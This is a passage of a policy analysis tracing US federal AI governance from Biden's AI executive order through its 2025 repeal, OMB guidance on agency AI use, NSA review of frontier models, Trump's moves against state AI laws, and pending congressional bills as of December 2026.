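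Villasenor's worry about a target list also applies to Trump's framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gathering sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It also noted that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model", the category that the classified test identifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposed that independent, federally funded research centers assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

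Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). They showed it to selected companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that this preview largely excluded smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

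Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had made the same argument in June. It pointed out that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model within weeks of the order, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Congressional Research Service also refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

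In public, Trump has continued to favor self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for future laws.

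The latest account suggests that the government exerts much firmer control in private. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and had asked companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, though it was unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei names neither the rejected models nor his sources, so this is weaker evidence than the open dispute over Fable. If he is right, companies face stronger pressure under Trump's voluntary framework than they did under Biden's compulsory rule, which only required them to report. Biden's thresholds were published in the Federal Register, so companies could work out whether the rule applied to them.

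## Did the order's work outlast it?

Turner Lee predicted that the order would weaken under a new president unless Congress acted. A year later, Brookings was more hopeful. In the introduction to its anniversary collection, it wrote that the order's principles "may outlive any possible repeal" because agencies were doing so much of the work themselves. Trump revoked the order less than three months later.

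### What agencies delivered

On 30 October 2024, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all", on schedule. Radsch's figure of 150 probably comes from Stanford University researchers, who had divided the order into that many requirements to track it.

The AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, had signed agreements with two leading developers to test their models before release. The National Science Foundation had launched its pilot of shared computing power and awarded resources to more than 150 research teams in 34 states. But it was generous to call the work "on schedule." The White House counted the differential privacy guidelines, for instance, though NIST had not finished them.

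In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, independently examined 13 requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. The sample was favorable because the auditors chose requirements on management and hiring that had clear deliverables and were due by the end of March 2024, and two of the 13 only obliged officials to "consider" something. Even so, the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, met one requirement late, issuing its framework for prioritizing new technologies in secure cloud systems on 27 June.

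Based on the two accounts together, agencies likely produced nearly everything Biden asked for, some of it late or in draft. The quality of that work is harder to judge from a count, but later events help to answer criticisms that three of the Brookings scholars made in 2023.

Kerry had worried that agencies lacked people who understood AI, and he called the order's "talent surge" an early test of whether the government could carry out the order. By October 2024 the government had hired more than 250 AI specialists, over 30 of them for a new AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security. That is a respectable start for a government that hires slowly, but it comes to about five people for each of the roughly fifty bodies with tasks under the order. Kerry did not return to the subject in his anniversary piece. Many of the new staff were easy to dismiss because federal employees usually spend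 their first year or two on probation. In early 2025 the Trump administration fired thousands of probationary workers.

Klein had complained in 2023 that Biden largely ignored finance. The order required one report from the Treasury, on how banks manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. A year later he called the Treasury's response "the gold standard". The Treasury had gone beyond the report. The council of financial regulators that it leads had held a two-day symposium on AI and financial stability, where Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen announced a public request for information on how financial firms use AI. Brookings co-hosted the symposium and Klein had written about it with a Treasury official, so he was not a detached judge. He also admitted that nobody yet knew what the regulators would do with the answers. The Treasury did this extra work under powers it already had, so the work didn't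 depend on the order staying in force.

Radsch's criticism held up better, because little was done to address it. In 2023 she had objected that the order paid too little attention to the Federal Trade Commission and to the advantages that a few large companies have in data, chips and cloud computing. In 2024 she wrote that the order still "does little to mitigate the monopolistic power of a handful of tech giants". She worried most that the government would come to depend on those companies as it bought more AI. She wanted it to regulate cloud providers as public utilities and to use its purchasing power to demand better products. The first idea would need legislation. OMB adopted a modest version of the second in October 2024, when it issued guidance (M-24-18) telling agencies to promote competition when they buy AI.

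### The guidance on the government's own AI

Kerry thought OMB's guidance to agencies on their own use of AI, known as M-24-10, was the order's most consequential product. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued it on 28 March 2024, the day it was due. The guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), set rules for AI that agencies build, use or buy, except as part of national security systems. Young also relied on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, so her rules covered independent regulators, which Biden had left out of the order.

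The guidance imposed its strictest duties on two kinds of AI use. "Rights-impacting" AI significantly affects matters such as a person's civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities or access to government services. "Safety-impacting" AI can endanger human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. To make these categories harder to evade, OMB listed uses that agencies had to presume were covered. Friedler's examples include software that monitors tenants in public housing, screens job applicants or identifies criminal suspects, and systems that control robots in a workplace.

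An agency that wanted software to rank its job applicants would have to presume that the software affected rights. Before relying on it, the agency would need to test it in conditions like those of its own hiring, compare the results for different demographic groups, and reduce any disparities. It would also have to include the software in its public list of AI uses and explain how it was managing the risks. These rules were much closer to what Turner Lee wanted than anything the order required of a private employer. Kerry expected some of the benefit to reach private customers anyway, because companies that sell to the government would have to build products that could meet the rules.

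But Young let each agency's chief AI officer waive individual requirements for a particular system. She also made the same officer responsible for promoting AI inside the agency and advocating its benefits to the public, which gave the officer a reason to be lenient about safeguards that would delay adoption.

Friedler approved of the rules but doubted that agencies would follow them. Besides the waivers, agencies could ask for extensions or interpret the categories narrowly. She had good reason for doubt, because the Justice Department had reported only four uses of AI in its 2023 list, none of them facial recognition, although GAO had found that the department used facial recognition extensively.

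Agencies did become more open. The lists they published in December 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses of AI, including more than 200 at the Justice Department. The safeguards were due on 1 December 2024, but agencies obtained extensions of up to a year for many of the uses that most affected the public, which moved those deadlines into the next presidency. GAO's experience also supports Friedler. In December 2023, after finding incomplete and inaccurate lists, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about older AI requirements. Agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

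### The repeal

Turner Lee and West discussed the order's prospects in the TechTank episode *What a Trump presidency means for tech* (Brookings, 2024), released on 12 November, a week after Trump won the election. The automatic transcript has many errors, but the main points are clear. West expected Trump to reverse the order on his first day or soon after. He thought agencies would use AI more under Trump, with fewer safeguards, and that states would regulate AI if the federal government did not.

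Turner Lee agreed that the order was easy to repeal, but she was less sure that the work already done under it could be undone. Agencies had appointed chief AI officers and written guidance that matched their own legal duties, and career staff had taken on much of the work. She seems to have compared the order to the cover of a book and wondered how Trump could get rid of the chapters as well. She noted that the incoming administration regarded federal workers as easy to remove, and removing them would be one way to undo the work.

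West was right about the timing. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one of 78 Biden-era actions on a single list. The text of the revocation, which Congress later printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), gives reasons for the list as a whole, chiefly concerning diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and contains no argument about AI.

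Turner Lee had been right to separate the order from the work done under it. The revocation removed Biden's instructions but did not cancel what agencies had already issued under them, so Trump signed another order three days later. In Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise its guidance, but OMB took 70, and M-24-10 stayed in force until then.

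The review treated some parts of the order differently from others. The table shows what happened to seven parts, and whether anything besides the order required the government to have them.

| Part of the order | Did another law or order require it? | What Trump's administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Public lists of agencies' AI uses | Yes, a 2022 statute and Trump's own 2020 order | Kept them |
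| OMB guidance on federal AI | Yes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 | Rewrote it in April 2025 |
| Chief AI officers | In part; Trump's 2020 order called for a responsible official | Kept them |
| AI Safety Institute | No | Renamed it and changed its purpose in June 2025 |
| Pilot of shared computing for researchers | No | Kept it |
| Reporting rule for AI developers | No; the Defense Production Act only permitted it | Dropped it |
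| OMB guidance on labeling AI content | No | Never issued it |

The most revealing change is to the OMB guidance. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on 3 April. In a statement published by the White House (2025), the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI. Yet the new guidance resembles the old one. OMB merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and still requires minimum practices for it. Agencies must stop using any such system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. OMB also kept the chief AI officers, the annual lists and the published compliance plans. The guidance still addresses some of the concerns about competition that Radsch had raised, advising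 agencies to avoid contracts that tie them to one supplier.

The losses are mostly in civil rights. M-25-21 does not separately require agencies to look for and reduce demographic disparities, though OMB still lists mitigating "any unlawful discrimination" among its aims. The AI in Government Act requires OMB's guidance to identify best practices for addressing discriminatory impact, so OMB could hardly have left discrimination out. The act also requires OMB to update the guidance by April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes M-25-21 as similar to Biden's guidance but more flexible and "agency-driven". That flexibility makes Friedler's worry about narrow interpretations more serious, even if an agency that complies in good faith would do much the same work as before.

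The AI Safety Institute had no statute of its own and survived in a different form. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden had made it the center of the government's testing of advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on cyber and biological risks, and added the task of resisting foreign regulation he thought burdensome to American companies. A year later, in Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the leading role to the NSA.

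The research computing pilot survived more easily. Universities in many states benefit from it, and it fits President Trump's goal of American leadership in AI. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended turning it into a lasting program.

The hopeful theory was partly right. Work inside agencies took longer to undo than the order itself, and Trump kept a good deal of it. But being inside an agency did not protect work that a president objected to. HUD withdrew its fair-housing guidance on AI advertising, which was as deeply embedded as anything else. Trump mainly kept work that helped the government use AI, a goal he shared with Biden, and work that Congress had already required. The survival of the work Congress required is good evidence for Turner Lee's argument about legislation, although she was thinking of laws that Congress had yet to pass, and these laws dated from 2020 and 2022.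 GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, drawn from five statutes, six executive orders, all signed by Trump, and three OMB documents.

### Trump and the states

West's other forecast, that states would regulate AI if the federal government did not, was already coming true when he made it. Colorado had passed a law in May 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models. As with privacy, Americans' protections began to vary by state.

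In December 2025 Trump responded with Executive Order 14365, which called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of fifty state ones. He singled out Colorado's law, which he said might force AI models to give false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. This dispute is about disparate impact, one of Turner Lee's main concerns.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump instead told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the most onerous laws, and states that had them would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill to override conflicting state laws,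 because he, like Biden, needed Congress to do what an executive order could not.

Turner Lee and West discussed the order on TechTank on 3 February 2026. In Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (2026), Turner Lee defended the states as "the protector of your grandmother's internet", because state attorneys general pursue fraud and scams. Turner Lee, who had written a book about people without good internet access, also objected to the threat to broadband money. She thought the White House was intent on stopping states from acting while doing nothing itself to protect consumers.

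West worried more about time. He argued that if states could not regulate AI for three or five years, the technology would be so embedded in everyday tools that regulation would become almost impossible. "Almost impossible" is too strong, since governments have often regulated industries, from cars to banking, long after people came to depend on them. But delay does make regulation more expensive, because companies and their customers have to change systems they already use.

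West was also too reassuring about the order's scope. He called it "fairly narrowly crafted" and said it exempted local rules on data centers and land use, as well as conservative states' laws on social media. The order's exceptions, which include child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft. They don't stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling it onerous. The order has no general exception for social media laws, though many of those laws concern children and might qualify on that ground.

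Turner Lee predicted part of this problem in the anniversary collection, where she warned that if Congress waited, states would fill the gap and make a national law harder to pass. Supporters of a state law have reason to oppose a weaker federal one, as the long disagreement over privacy had already shown.

### Congress in December 2026

Three years after Turner Lee said the order would "nudge" Congress, legislators were working on serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models, though none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

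The proposals differ in how much they would demand of companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, revised her FRONTIER Act so that it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further, putting government evaluators inside AI companies, making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

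It is hard to say how much Biden influenced these proposals in Congress. They give the job to the department he chose to receive companies' reports and, like his order, they focus on testing. But models advanced so much between 2023 and 2026 that Congress would probably have taken an interest without him. The proposals also cover only part of what Turner Lee hoped for. A law on the most powerful models would do little for someone refused a flat or a loan by a much simpler program, and it would not restore the duty to check federal systems for demographic disparities.

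None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so they conflict with the policy Trump set out in Executive Order 14365. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.
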